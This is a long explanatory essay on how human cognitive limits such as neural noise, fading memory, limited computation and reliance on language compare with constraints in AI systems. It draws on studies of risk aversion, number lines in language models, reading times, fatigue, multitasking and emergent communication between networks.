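Many people take a certain $10 over a coin toss that pays $22 for heads and nothing for tails, although the toss is worth $11 on average. Economists usually explain caution about risk by saying that an extra dollar matters less the richer a person is. But the economist Matthew Rabin pointed out in 2000 that, to explain caution over such small sums, this effect would have to be so strong that the same person would also refuse extremely favourable large bets.

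Khaw, Li and Woodford (2021), in *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, derive the caution from noise instead. They assume that the brain represents an amount X by a value r_X, drawn from a normal distribution with mean log X and standard deviation ν. The logarithm means that $10 and $20 are as far apart as $100 and $200. The person also has a sense of which amounts are common, and σ is the spread of those amounts on the same logarithmic scale. The best estimate of an amount then rises with r_X at a slope of

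β = σ² / (σ² + ν²)

which is 1 without noise and smaller with it. A slope below 1 pulls each estimate towards a typical amount, as is sensible for anyone with an unreliable reading.

Now offer the person a sure amount C or a probability p of winning X. Someone who simply wants the most money on average takes the gamble if p times the estimate of X exceeds the estimate of C. Taking logarithms turns this into

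r_X − r_C > (1/β) log(1/p)

On average the left side equals log(X/C), so the person is equally likely to choose either option when

X/C = (1/p)^(1/β)

For a coin toss (p = 0.5), the prize has to be twice the sure amount if there is no noise. If β = 0.8, meaning the noise is half as large as the spread of common amounts, the prize has to be 2^1.25, or about 2.4, times the sure amount. For a sure $10, the required prize rises from $20 to about $23.80. This person doesn't dislike risk, but requires a larger prize because noise makes the gap between the two amounts seem smaller.

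The rule predicts that only the ratio of the amounts matters. Khaw and colleagues tested this on 20 Columbia University students, who each made several hundred choices between a sure amount, from $5.55 to $31.40, and a 58% chance of a larger one. The researchers used awkward numbers to discourage exact arithmetic. When plotted against the ratio X/C, the students' choices fell on nearly the same curve for every sure amount except the largest, whose curve differed somewhat. Students who chose more randomly also tended to be more cautious, as the theory predicts, because the same noise causes both.

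In a 2023 study listed in *Models of Imprecise Cognition*, Miguel Barretto-Garcia, Woodford and colleagues used brain scans to measure how precisely people's parietal cortex represented quantities in a task that didn't involve money. People with more precise representations made steadier and less cautious financial choices. Showing the payoffs in a format that was harder to read made people more cautious. This is good evidence that noise contributes to caution, but the claim that only the ratio matters has needed revision. In later experiments, reported in a paper revised in May 2026, Khaw, Li and Woodford found that the size of the stakes does affect how much extra people demand for taking a risk, and they now explain this with a more elaborate model of noise.

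### Number lines in language models

Language models have no neural noise, but in *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) found something like the brain's logarithmic number line inside these models. They reduced the models' internal activity for different numbers to positions on a single line and measured how the spacing grew from one power of ten to the next. A value of 1 means logarithmic spacing, and 10 means even spacing. Along the direction in which activity varied most, values ranged from 0.54 to 1.33 across six models, but along the direction that best predicted the numbers, they ranged from 1.15 to almost 15. Strings of random letters were also compressed in several models, so some of the compression may be unrelated to quantity.

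Stronger evidence comes from *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026), which compared the distances between numbers' representations in three models of 7 to 8 billion weights. Logarithmic spacing fitted better than even spacing in every layer of the main analysis. A likely reason is that small numbers appear more often in text, which makes it more useful to distinguish them finely. They were much more common among six million whole numbers in a sample of web pages. Cacioli concludes that the statistics of text may be enough to produce logarithmic spacing without any biological constraint, but acknowledges that nobody varied those statistics to check.

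The spacing didn't reliably affect behaviour. Llama needed a difference of about 20% to tell two quantities apart, which is within the human range, though the estimate was very uncertain. Mistral needed 53%, despite having the same kind of number line. Cacioli also altered the models' activity along the direction that represents size. In Llama, doing this in an early layer affected comparisons, but doing it in the late layer where the logarithmic pattern was strongest had almost no specific effect.

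Even a perfect logarithmic line would make a model turn down good bets only if the model's readings were also imprecise. In Khaw and colleagues' formula, β equals 1 whenever the noise is zero, with or without the logarithm.

### How language models gamble

*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) found that most of the nine recent models it tested usually chose the option worth more on average, and preferred the sure option when both were worth the same. Noisy number coding would predict that preference, but so would a habit of cautious phrasing. The models showed little loss aversion. People typically weigh a loss about twice as heavily as an equal gain, while estimates for the models ranged from 0.88 to 1.59 times as heavily.

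Explicit reasoning makes the models' choices more exact. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), models followed average value more closely with their thinking mode on. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) reports that models have become more neutral about risk over time, and suggests that newer ones calculate the average value of each option and bring in fewer other considerations. This fits Khaw and colleagues' theory rather well, because the theory exempts anyone who works out a bet with exact arithmetic, as a model does when it writes out its calculation.

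The caution that remains doesn't seem to come from noise. In a gambling test in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), two models were more cautious than people and three were less cautious. Noise in number coding should make a model cautious about lotteries in general, but models often give other reasons for their caution. In *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote, to explain a cautious answer, that "my core programming is based on safety and risk avoidance". Most of Anthropic's models were relatively bold in a survey about risky activities but cautious with lotteries, and the two measures were not significantly correlated across all models.

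Developers' training and human text are more likely sources, as *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) also proposes. A direct test would check whether models that are worse at telling amounts apart are also more cautious and less consistent, as is true of people.

### Randomness in AI systems

AI systems also have randomness, but it enters at different points. Dropout, which switches off units at random during training, is the closest counterpart to an unreliable synapse. It pushes a network to spread information across many units, so that losing a few does little harm. But developers often train large language models without dropout, and when they do use it, they normally turn it off once training ends, whereas a brain has to keep using the unreliable parts it learned with.

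When a language model writes, most of the randomness comes from sampling. The network calculates a score sᵢ for every possible next token, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/T)

The temperature setting, T, controls how random the choice is. If only two tokens are possible and one scores 1 point higher, the software picks the higher-scoring token 73% of the time at T = 1 and 88% at T = 0.5. Always picking the highest-scoring token removes the randomness, and Cacioli did this when testing the models' comparisons.

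Sampling can make a model's choices as variable as a person's, but it happens after the network has compared the options. Suppose a model gives the same score to a gamble and a sure payment of equal value. Sampling will then pick each half the time. In Khaw and colleagues' theory, the noise comes before the comparison, and people prefer the sure payment because of how the brain tries to correct for that noise. Sampling can still affect later steps, since each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next step. It also affects reinforcement learning, because the model learns from attempts that contain its own random choices.

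Rounding is a third source of error, because many models use numbers of only 16 bits to save memory and time. In one common format, bfloat16, the representable numbers near 10 are 0.0625 apart, while those just below 1,000 are 4 apart. The error grows with the number, as the noise in a muscle grows with its force. But it is at most about 0.4%, compared with over 20% at many synapses. When Cacioli compared bfloat16 with a more precise 16-bit format, the results correlated at 0.9999 or better. Rounding is also repeatable, since the same calculation in the same order gives the same error. Chips can add numbers in a different order from one run to the next, and the small differences that result occasionally change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks.

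A single flipped bit can ruin a calculation, so digital computers use a good deal of energy to keep ones and zeros apart, as The Transmitter points out. *Exploiting noise as a resource for computation and learning* describes artificial networks of spiking units with noise built in, on the view that brains may benefit from it. If developers adopted chips that saved energy by tolerating errors, their networks would have to cope with unreliable parts during use as well as in training, and the noise-based explanations of human traits would apply to them more directly.

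## Limited memory and limited computation

Each person has one brain and can't add to it the way developers add chips to an AI system. Working memory, the store that holds whatever someone is thinking about, has room for only a few items. People therefore have to find ways of thinking that work within these limits.

### Subgoals

People usually solve a Rubik's cube in stages, for example by completing one side first. Their methods fit into a short booklet, and the fastest take around 50 moves. Exhaustive computer analysis has shown that no position needs more than 20, but the shortest solutions follow so little pattern that Griffiths compares them to a gigantic lookup table.

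Subgoals save computation because the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. If every step offers 10 options and the goal is 6 steps away, there are 10⁶, or a million, plans to check. A subgoal halfway splits the search into two searches of 3 steps each, with 2,000 plans in all. Even if the subgoal lies off the shortest route, so that each half takes 4 steps, there are only 20,000 plans to check.

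Griffiths concludes that subgoals are a consequence of scarce computation and not a necessary part of intelligence. A system with enough computation could plan to the end without them. Experts at the board game Go have called some AI moves alien because they couldn't identify a goal behind them. The systems chose those moves for a small expected advantage many steps later.

Solving a problem without subgoals can take a great deal of computation, however. The cube has about 43 quintillion positions, and Herbert Kociemba's widely used computer method also works in two stages, first bringing the cube into a restricted set of positions and then solving it from there. Language models have two further reasons to work in stages. They learn from human text, which is full of step-by-step plans, and they do a limited amount of computation per token, so they have to spread a long problem over many tokens.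 AI will therefore probably use subgoals unless it has plenty of computation for the size of the problem.

Falk Lieder and Griffiths have turned this reasoning into a general theory called resource rationality. The best strategy s is the one that maximises the expected benefit minus the cost of the thinking it takes:

s* = argmax_s ( E[benefit of s] − E[cost of thinking with s] )

In the example above, suppose a system loses 1 point for each step it takes and c points for each plan it checks. It loses 6 + 1,000,000c points if it plans all the way and 8 + 20,000c points if it takes the detour through the subgoal. The detour is better whenever c is more than about two millionths of a point. Two equally rational systems can therefore behave differently just because one loses more points for each plan it checks.

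The theory's weakness is that almost any behaviour looks optimal if researchers are free to choose how much effort they assume thinking takes. It needs independent measurements of that effort, and reading provides some, because researchers can time it word by word.

### Reading with a fading memory

People read a word more slowly when it is unexpected, so a language model's surprisal helps predict reading times. Readers forget the exact wording of a sentence almost as soon as they have read it, while a transformer has access to every earlier word in its input. Some cognitive scientists think that a limited memory helps children learn language, drawing on Jeffrey Elman's experiments with networks whose memory grew during training.

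Thamma and Heilbron (2025), in *Human-like Fleeting Memory Improves Language Learning but Impairs Reading Time Prediction*, tested this with an added-constraint experiment. They trained transformers of 13.7 million weights on 10 million words, about as much language as children hear in their first two to five years. Some of the networks had perfect memory. In the others, the researchers multiplied the attention given to a token d places back by a retention factor:

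B(d) = 1 if d < E

B(d) = 1 − ((d − E + 1)/(n − E))ᵏ if d ≥ E

Here E is the length of a buffer in which memory is perfect, n is the longest input the network can take, and k sets the speed of forgetting. For example, with k = 0.2 and 250 tokens beyond the buffer, retention is 67% for the first of those tokens, 47% for the tenth and 17% for the hundredth. The main comparisons used ten random seeds, and networks with the same seed had the same starting weights and received the data in the same order.

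Forgetting without a buffer made the networks slightly worse at predicting text. They misspelled words because the decay weakened the links between neighbouring pieces of a word. With a buffer of 10 tokens, or about seven words, the networks with decay predicted text better than those with perfect memory. The improvement in loss was small, about the size of the usual difference between random seeds, but consistent. On a test of choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair, accuracy rose by 1 percentage point, and by 2.3 points in networks trained on 100 million words.

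The constraint modelled on human memory helped the same networks learn, but they became worse at predicting how long people take to read each word. This was true both for people who pressed a button to reveal the next word and for people whose eye movements were recorded as they read newspaper articles.

Both results have caveats. Thamma and Heilbron added the buffer after plain decay failed, although the buffer then helped across a range of settings whenever the decay was strong enough. They expect the benefit to fade in models trained on billions of words, which can learn from the data that nearby words matter most. Other researchers found that a different bias towards recent words improves predictions of reading times, so the harm may depend on the form of forgetting. People also forget more selectively than a smooth curve implies, remembering some distant words and losing some recent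 ones.

### Do better models read less like people?

For years, language models that predicted text better also predicted reading times better, but in more powerful models the relationship reverses. Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, compared models with the eye movements of 470 readers. Reading times correlated best with two simple statistics, how common a word is and how often it follows the word before it. They correlated less well with statistics about sequences of three to five words. Neural models matched readers best at about the stage of training when their predictions most resembled these simple statistics, and the match worsened with further training.

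Michaelov and Levy suggest that readers run out of time. The eyes usually stay on a word for less than 250 milliseconds, and the brain has to start planning the next eye movement before it has finished processing the preceding word. If Michaelov and Levy are right, time limits reading more than memory does in this case.

Models also copy in a way that people can't. Aoyama and Wilcox's *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) found that models' match with human readers tends to peak when specialised parts of the attention mechanism appear during training. Some of these parts copy earlier text. After seeing A followed by B, they predict B the next time A appears. Suppressing the specialised parts during training made the match decline less after its peak, but switching off single parts in trained models gave mixed results.

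People and language models differ when they reread a text. *The Effect of Surprisal on Reading Times* (2024), by Gruteke Klein, Meiri and colleagues, used data from 360 people who read some articles twice. When the researchers also gave the models the text twice, surprisal on the second pass was close to zero and did not predict reading times. On their second reading, people still spent longer on words that are hard to predict from the paragraph alone, though the effect was weaker than on the first.

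Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025) object in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* that such comparisons use only a model's final layer. They took predictions from the inner layers of 21 models by passing each layer's activity straight to the output step. The best inner layers of large models matched human data at least as well as small models did. Early layers fitted quick measures, such as how long the eyes rest on a word, and later layers tended to fit slower ones, including a brain response about 400 milliseconds after the word appears. Exceptions included one set of timed word choices and several languages other than English.

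A large model has more layers, and so more chances of a good match, but this can't be the whole explanation, because typically about 80% of the inner layers in large models beat the best score of any final layer in the same model family. The two sides also disagree less than they seem to. Kuribayashi and colleagues found that early layers make little use of context and resemble statistics about pairs of words, which Michaelov and Levy say reading follows. Large models apparently first compute something like a reader's rough expectation, then a much better one that they use for their output.

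In ordinary text, the hard sentences also tend to contain rare or long words, so none of this isolates memory. In *STRUCTURALCOST*, Nusbaumer, de-Dios-Flores and colleagues (2026) therefore wrote sets of sentences with the same subject and verb but different words between them, such as "The violinist that the conductor followed leaves the stage". They timed 475 people reading the sentences word by word, and converted the models' surprisal into milliseconds using a rate estimated from other texts. The table gives an example of each sentence type, the average reading time at the main verb, and the time predicted from Pythia-1.4B, a model with 1.4 billion weights.

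| Words between "violinist" and "leaves" | Reading time at the verb (ms) | Slowdown in people (ms) | Slowdown predicted from the model (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 490 | – | – |
| in the large orchestra | 512 | 22 | −0.1 |
| that followed the conductor | 539 | 49 | −1.3 |
| that the conductor followed | 583 | 93 | 0.0 |
| that followed the conductor that worked in the orchestra | 504 | 14 | −1.5 |
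| that the conductor that the whole orchestra admired followed | 553 | 63 | 0.4 |

Surprisal was higher after the harder of the four-word phrases, so the neural models were sensitive to the structure. But the predicted slowdowns were far too small, and larger models did no better. This is probably because people have to retrieve the subject from a fading memory, while a transformer can attend to it equally easily from any distance. One small model, Mamba-130M, compresses everything it has read into a fixed-size memory, and it matched readers best at nine words, though only modestly.

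The data are also hard for theories of memory to explain. Sentences with two nested clauses should be the hardest under these theories, yet people read the verbs in them faster than the verbs in sentences with one. Nusbaumer and colleagues suggest that readers adapt to the structure after seeing it once. Readers may also have given up on working out who followed whom. The researchers can't check this, because an error left them with only each person's overall comprehension score.

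### Effort, fatigue and boredom

People avoid hard thinking, tire of it and get bored. In 2013 Robert Kurzban and colleagues proposed that the feeling of effort tracks an opportunity cost. Working memory and attention can serve only a few tasks at a time, so using them for one task means giving up the next best use, and the more valuable that use is, the harder the task feels. Homework should therefore feel harder with a phone on the desk, and a tired student should recover quickly if the homework suddenly pays well.

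Antonius Wiehler and colleagues proposed a metabolic explanation for mental fatigue in 2022. They compared people who did demanding mental tasks over a day with people who did easier ones. Möller (2022), in *Considerations on gradual glutamate accumulation related to cognitive task performance*, reports that the first group had more glutamate in the lateral prefrontal cortex, a region that helps control attention, while a visual area showed no difference. Glutamate excites neurons and can harm them if too much builds up outside cells. On this account, concentration becomes harder to sustain because the brain has to clear the glutamate away. The scans can't confirm this, since they measure all the glutamate in a region, and most of it is inside cells.

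Some evidence suggests that fatigue is more than a judgement that there are better things to do. According to the review *Interstitial Ion Regulation in Cognitive Fatigability and Delayed Recovery*, brain activity takes several minutes to return to its earlier pattern after a working-memory task, and longer after a harder one. *Neural fatigue by passive induction* reports that repeated exposure to a flickering pattern of lines can alone cause cognitive fatigue. If fatigue were only a judgement about better things to do, it would end with the task and wouldn't depend on which neurons had been active.

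The two explanations may apply to different states. *Operational drift*, a critique of research on whether nature restores attention, argues that tasks of five to ten minutes mostly bore people, and that real fatigue requires sustained, demanding work. Boredom fits the opportunity-cost explanation, and exhaustion after a long day fits the metabolic one.

On the metabolic account, AI should not get fatigued. Answering a request doesn't change the model's weights, so it starts the millionth request in the same state as the first. A hot chip may slow down, but it still does the same calculations. Models often become less reliable in very long conversations, which can look like tiredness, but the cause is the length of the input. Resting doesn't help, but starting a new conversation removes the problem at once.

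The opportunity-cost account is about any system that has to divide a limited resource between tasks. A chatbot answering a single question has nothing else to do, and other users' questions go to other copies or run alongside. An agent with a fixed budget for many tasks is in a different position. If g is what it expects to gain from another minute on the current task and ρ is what that minute would gain elsewhere, it does best to switch when

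g < ρ

Reinforcement learning that rewards the total across all tasks should favour this behaviour. The agent would drop tasks that had stopped adding to the total, much as a bored person drops a task, though the argument doesn't imply that the agent would feel bored.

### Limits that come from sharing

Some limits that look biological don't need a biological cause. Sebastian Musslick, Jonathan Cohen and others trace people's difficulty doing two things at once to representations that several tasks share. According to *Efficiency of learning vs. processing* (2020), networks tend to learn shared representations because what they learn for one task then helps with another, but tasks that share a representation interfere if the network does them at the same time.

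Interference can arise even between tasks that seem separate. A network that has learned to read words aloud and to point at colours can do both at once, because the two tasks use different inputs and outputs. If it has also learned to name colours aloud, the colour it is pointing at can intrude on its speech. *A Graph-Theoretic Approach to Multitasking* (Alon, Cohen and colleagues, 2016) treats each task as a line from an input to an output. A network can do a set of tasks together without interference if no two of them share an input or output, and no other learned task links the input of one to the output of another. A network with ten inputs and ten outputs that has learned only one task per input, each with its own output, can do all ten at once. If it has learned all 100 combinations, it can do only one at a time. Alon and colleagues proved that there is a trade-off between the number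 of connections and the capacity for multitasking, whatever the network's design.

*Topological limits to parallel processing capability of network architectures* (2017) studies such limits in an ordinary network with 100 hidden units. The network performs several tasks at once when the researchers switch on several task inputs. It has no shortage of energy or time. A larger network could keep the tasks separate, but it would lose the benefit of learning them together.

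The same problem arises when a network processes an image of several objects. It can represent a red square by combining "red" with "square", which lets it apply what it has learned about red things to new shapes. But if the image also contains a green circle, the network has to keep track of which colour goes with which shape. People who get only a glimpse of such an image sometimes report a red circle. With more time, they avoid the mistake by attending to one object at a time.

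Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, found similar errors in models that accept both pictures and text, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5. The models always found a green circle among up to 50 red ones. When they had to find a green L among red Ls and green Ts, accuracy was about 90% with five objects and fell steeply with more. The models counted up to five objects well and then got much worse, which is similar to the limit of four to six for people who have no time to count. They also counted better when the objects differed in colour and shape, and made more mistakes in describing a scene when its objects shared features in ways that made them easy to confuse.

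Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, examined the internal workings of Qwen2.5-VL, an open model. Its representations of coloured letters fitted a scheme of shared features better than one with a separate code for each combination, and its attention went mostly to wrong objects that shared a feature with the target. The researchers then trained two versions on pictures of up to 10 objects, one to state the position of each object in turn before answering and the other to answer directly. With 11 to 15 objects, the version that stated positions still counted well, while the other's accuracy fell to zero at the larger counts. This is a good case of convergence, because taking objects one at a time helps people and networks for the same reason.

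The numerical limit is much less universal. Wick (2026), in *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, asked several models to find a red T among 32 letters that included red Ls and black Ts. GPT-4o did no better than chance, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were right 98% of the time. Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Give the Model a Finger*, measured how many dots nine models could count with at least 80% accuracy. Grok 4.20 could count 3, GPT-5 mini 7 and two Gemini models 150. Photographs were harder, and the best score on scenes with 8 to 80 objects was 52%.

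Jia and colleagues also let the models put numbered tags on the objects, as a child points while counting. This seldom helped, and it hurt models that placed the tags inaccurately. Haputhanthri and colleagues had trained their model to point, so the benefit of pointing probably depends on learning the skill, not just having the tool.

The similarity between models and people in 2024 was therefore real but partly temporary. Shared representations make interference likely in any network that generalises well, but the point at which it limits performance depends on the model's size, its training and whether it can process objects one at a time.

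### Counterpart constraints in AI

Three limits in AI systems resemble limited memory and computation. One is the context window, the longest input that a model can take. In a standard transformer, each token attends to all earlier ones, so an input of n tokens needs about n²/2 comparisons, and doubling the length roughly quadruples them. The model can look up the exact wording of any sentence in the window but has no access to text outside it. Human memory fades more gradually and tends to keep the gist. Agents on long jobs often work around the limit by summarizing their earlier work, which also keeps the gist but loses the exact wording.

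The other two limits apply to reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a thinking budget caps how many tokens they can use for it. A length penalty instead makes every token count against the model during reinforcement learning. If a correct answer is worth 1 point and each token costs λ, the average reward for using n tokens is

R(n) = P(correct after n tokens) − λn

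which has the same form as resource rationality. Suppose that the chance of success is 1 − e^(−n/h), where h measures how hard the problem is. The reward is then highest at

n* = h ln(1/(λh))

or at zero if λh is 1 or more. With λ = 0.0002, the best length is about 390 tokens for an easy problem (h = 100) and about 1,600 for a harder one (h = 1,000). For a very hard problem (h = 10,000), the best policy is not to try. A model trained with this penalty should learn to match its effort to the difficulty and to give up on hopeless cases, as people do.

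Wick's experiments, which measured effort by the number of reasoning tokens, show some of this pattern. When the target was present, GPT-5.5 used about 5 more tokens for each additional letter, much as people take longer to search a fuller display. Claude Opus 4.8, which adjusts how much it reasons, used only about five tokens on a typical trial and was just as accurate. But GPT-5.5's effort grew faster with each added letter when the target was present, whereas people slow down more when it is absent, because they have to check every letter. Wick didn't test what caused these patterns, and a length penalty is only one possible cause.

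The effect of a limit also depends on when it applies. A cap or penalty on reasoning during training leads the updates to favour shortcuts, rough estimates and early decisions about which problems deserve effort. If a model trained without a cap and a user later imposes one, the weights stay the same and the reasoning may stop halfway.

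## Minds that cannot be copied and must use language

Because people can't copy knowledge from one brain to another, someone who knows how to repair an engine has to explain or demonstrate it, and the learner has to work out what they meant. This is slow. At 150 words a minute and, say, 10 bits of information per word, speech carries 25 bits per second. At that rate, reading out the weights of a large model, with 100 billion weights of 16 bits each, would take about 2,000 years. A data link of 10 gigabits per second can copy the same weights in under three minutes.

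Griffiths describes several ways people get around this limit. Teachers choose good examples so that pupils with little time don't have to find them alone. Division of labour gives each person more practice at fewer things, and writing keeps what they learned available after they die. Over generations this produces cumulative culture, in which people start from what others have worked out and add to it. A Go player can draw on far more than one lifetime of play by studying what earlier players wrote about the game.

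Griffiths argues that AI systems need language and teaching only if they consist of separate agents that can't share their internal states. Many systems at least partly fit this description. Developers can't simply copy weights between models of different designs, so they often pass skills to a smaller model by training it on a larger model's answers, which is a kind of teaching. Copies of one model that work on different parts of a job usually send each other text. But engineers chose these arrangements and can change them, for example by giving one agent the complete record of another's work.

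### A code invented from scratch

Signalling games, which the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969, can help show which features of language depend on human constraints, because the networks that play them see no human text. Two networks start with random weights and no words, and have to invent a code. In Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019), in *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, each round went as follows:

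1. The speaker network received one of 1,000 meanings, which were just arbitrary labels. As with words, some were much more common than others. The most common came up 13% of the time, and the r-th most common 1/r times as often as that.
2. The speaker chose symbols one at a time from a fixed alphabet until it chose a stop symbol or reached the limit of 30.
3. The listener network read the whole message and picked one of the 1,000 meanings.
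4. The update changed both networks to make the right answer more likely.

Nobody told the networks what any message should mean. The successful pairs got more than 99% of the meanings right.

### Short words for common things

Giving short words to common meanings saves a good deal of effort. Suppose that a language has four meanings, with frequencies of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. If their words have 1, 2, 3 and 3 symbols, the average length is

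0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.125 × 3 + 0.125 × 3 = 1.75

With the lengths reversed, it is

0.5 × 3 + 0.25 × 3 + 0.125 × 2 + 0.125 × 1 ≈ 2.63

The second language takes 50% more symbols, but a listener can understand both equally well. A loss that counts only misunderstandings therefore does not favor the first.

The networks gave the most common meanings the longest messages, the opposite of the human pattern, and nearly all their messages were close to the limit of 30 symbols. Chaabouni and colleagues traced this to the listener. Untrained speakers had no preference for long messages, but even untrained listeners responded more distinctly to the long messages of trained speakers than to English words or an optimally short code. Long messages were easier to tell apart, and speakers faced no penalty for sending them. People behave similarly in experiments where longer messages take no extra effort,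 which supports Zipf's view that effort keeps common words short.

The researchers then added a penalty of γ per symbol to the loss. With γ = 0.5, common meanings got shorter messages than rare ones. But fewer pairs learned to communicate, and with much larger values of γ none did.

Rita, Chaabouni and Dupoux (2020) found in a follow-up, *LazImpa*, that most of each long message was padding. They replaced symbols at random to see which ones affected the listener's answer. Only about three per message did, all near the end. With the padding removed, message lengths followed the human pattern after all.

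Rita and colleagues made the listener impatient by having it guess after every symbol and averaging the loss over all its guesses, so early information paid off. They also made the speaker lazy, but only once the pair could communicate. If p is the share of meanings that get across, weighted by frequency, the penalty per symbol was

γ = p⁴⁵ / 10

This is about 0.0009 at 90% accuracy and 0.064 at 99%. The table compares the average lengths of several codes, weighted by how often each meaning is used. The random typist hits keys blindly, including the stop key, and discards any message it has already used.

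| Code | Average length in symbols |
|---|---|
| Networks with no cost for length | 29.4 |
| Random typist | 21.3 |
| Networks with a constant length penalty | 7.2 |
| Networks with a lazy speaker and an impatient listener | 3.8 |
| English, 1,000 most common words | 3.7 |
| Shortest possible code | 2.3 |

An impatient listener alone was enough to make messages for common meanings shorter than those for rare ones, although messages still averaged around 20 symbols. A lazy speaker alone had almost no effect, because shortening a message cut off the informative part at the end, which lowered accuracy and so switched off the length penalty.

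The human pattern can therefore come from the speaker's effort, the listener's haste or, as critics of Zipf have long argued, chance. With a small alphabet, a random typist soon uses up the short messages, and common meanings tend to get them because they come up first. Untrained speakers in the experiment behaved exactly like this typist, so with a small alphabet, training for accuracy alone removed a pattern that chance would have produced.

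### Codes built from parts

Human language is compositional, meaning that the sense of a phrase follows from the senses of its parts. A compositional language needs 12 words to name every combination of eight colours and four shapes, while a language with an unrelated name for each combination needs 32. The smaller vocabulary matters most to new learners, who can understand "purple star" without having heard the phrase before.

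Li and Bowling (2019), in *Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication*, tested whether a steady supply of new learners makes a code compositional. They trained a speaker to describe 32 objects in messages of two symbols. Training lasted 300,000 steps, either with the same listener throughout or with a new, untrained listener every 6,000 steps. They measured structure by topographic similarity, the correlation between how alike two objects are and how alike their messages are. A perfectly compositional code scores 1. The score rose to 0.59 with new listeners and fell to 0.51 with a single listener. Speakers in both conditions communicated about 97% of the objects successfully.

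The difference is small, but it is an average over 1,000 runs. In a separate test, new listeners learned a compositional code much faster than one with the same messages shuffled among the objects, which supports the explanation. *Compositional Languages Emerge in a Neural Iterated Learning Model* (2020) reports the same advantage in learning speed and uses successive generations of networks to amplify it. Galke and Raviv consider periodic resets the most reliable way to get compositional codes.

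Resets only loosely resemble one human generation replacing another. When Li and Bowling used ten listeners and replaced them at different times, structure stayed at about 0.56. It reached 0.59 only when they replaced all ten at once. Human generations overlap, so replacing every listener at once, which worked best for the networks, is less realistic. Resets may also be less necessary than they seemed. According to Galke and Raviv, a later analysis of codes from networks without resets found compositional structure that topographic similarity had missed where a code had several forms for one meaning.

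Larger groups of people tend to develop more systematic languages, presumably because nobody can remember a different way of speaking for every partner. Larger groups of identical networks don't, because they have enough capacity to store all those variations. Galke and Raviv describe two changes that at least partly restored the effect: giving each network a different learning rate, and linking speaking and listening within each agent, since people do both.

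### Word order and endings

English relies mainly on word order to show who did what to whom, while Russian marks these roles with word endings and allows freer order. Many languages show this trade-off, but it did not clearly appear in earlier simulations where neural networks learned a language from one another in a chain, including those in *The Effect of Efficient Messaging and Input Variability* (2021).

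In *Communication Drives the Emergence of Language Universals in Neural Agents* (2023), Lian, Bisazza and Verhoef taught networks two small languages in which two-thirds of grammatical objects carried a marker. In one language the subject always came first, so the marker was redundant. In the other, subject and object came in either order, so "Tom Jerry chase" was ambiguous without a marker. In an earlier experiment, people who learned such languages used the marker more when the order was free.

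The networks first learned by imitation. Pairs of them then learned to communicate through reinforcement learning, and a human-like trade-off appeared, although some details differed. Galke and Raviv count this as a human pattern that needs no added bias. It does need a reward for being understood, but that reward reflects the purpose of communication, not a biological limit. The trade-off is therefore a better candidate for convergence than short words are.

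### Predicting the next sound

No known principle of communication forces a language to have a word for "cat". In Futrell and Hahn (2025), in *Linguistic structure from a bottleneck on sequential information processing*, an imaginary language has one word for a cat's head and a dog's head together, and another for their two bodies. The paper explains why people don't talk like this by their limited capacity to predict what comes next. It measures the demands on that capacity by predictive information, the amount that a listener must know about the past to predict the future as well as possible:

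E = (h₁ − h) + (h₂ − h) + (h₃ − h) + …

Here hₙ is the average uncertainty about the next symbol, in bits, for a listener who remembers only the previous n − 1 symbols, and h is the uncertainty that remains with unlimited memory. In the endless sequence abab…, the next letter is uncertain by 1 bit unless the listener remembers the previous letter, so E = 1. In aabbaabb…, it is uncertain by 1 bit unless the listener remembers the previous two letters, so E = 2. For fair coin tosses, memory doesn't reduce the uncertainty, so E = 0.

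In one simulation, Futrell and Hahn compared every way of encoding three independent, weighted coin tosses in three letters. Only codes that gave each coin its own letter reached the lowest predictive information, 2 bits, while one code without this structure had 2.17. When two of the coins were strongly related, however, the best code combined them in a single "word". The features of a cat nearly always occur together, which may be why "cat" has no separate parts for whiskers and tail. Mixing the letters of two words together also raised predictive information. In vocabulary lists from 61 languages, the actual words always had lower predictive information than versions with scrambled sounds.

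These results fit the idea that limited prediction shaped language, but they don't rule out other causes. Learners who hear few examples would also favour systematic codes. Futrell and Hahn answer that the need to generalise doesn't explain why languages divide meanings where they do, or why the sounds of a word stay together. This is a good reply, but a stronger test would be to have networks invent codes with and without a limit on prediction.

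### Language models outside familiar language

Language models learn short common words, compositional grammar and compact phrases from human text, but they are less reliably human-like when they have to adapt language to a new situation. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person who first tells a visitor to meet on the eighth-floor patio of the computer science building, and the next time just says "the patio". Multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, tend to keep giving full descriptions. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) notes that they understand shortened descriptions nearly as well as people do, so the difficulty is mainly in producing them.

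Vaduguru and colleagues trained a model with 12 billion weights in simulated games where a speaker repeatedly describes pictures and a listener picks them out. They rewarded the model for descriptions that were both successful and short. In later games with people, its descriptions of photographs became 41% shorter over the course of a game, while its success rate rose by about 15%. The model needed both rewards to learn this. A version rewarded only for success made its messages 7% longer, and one rewarded only for brevity wrote short messages that were harder to understand.

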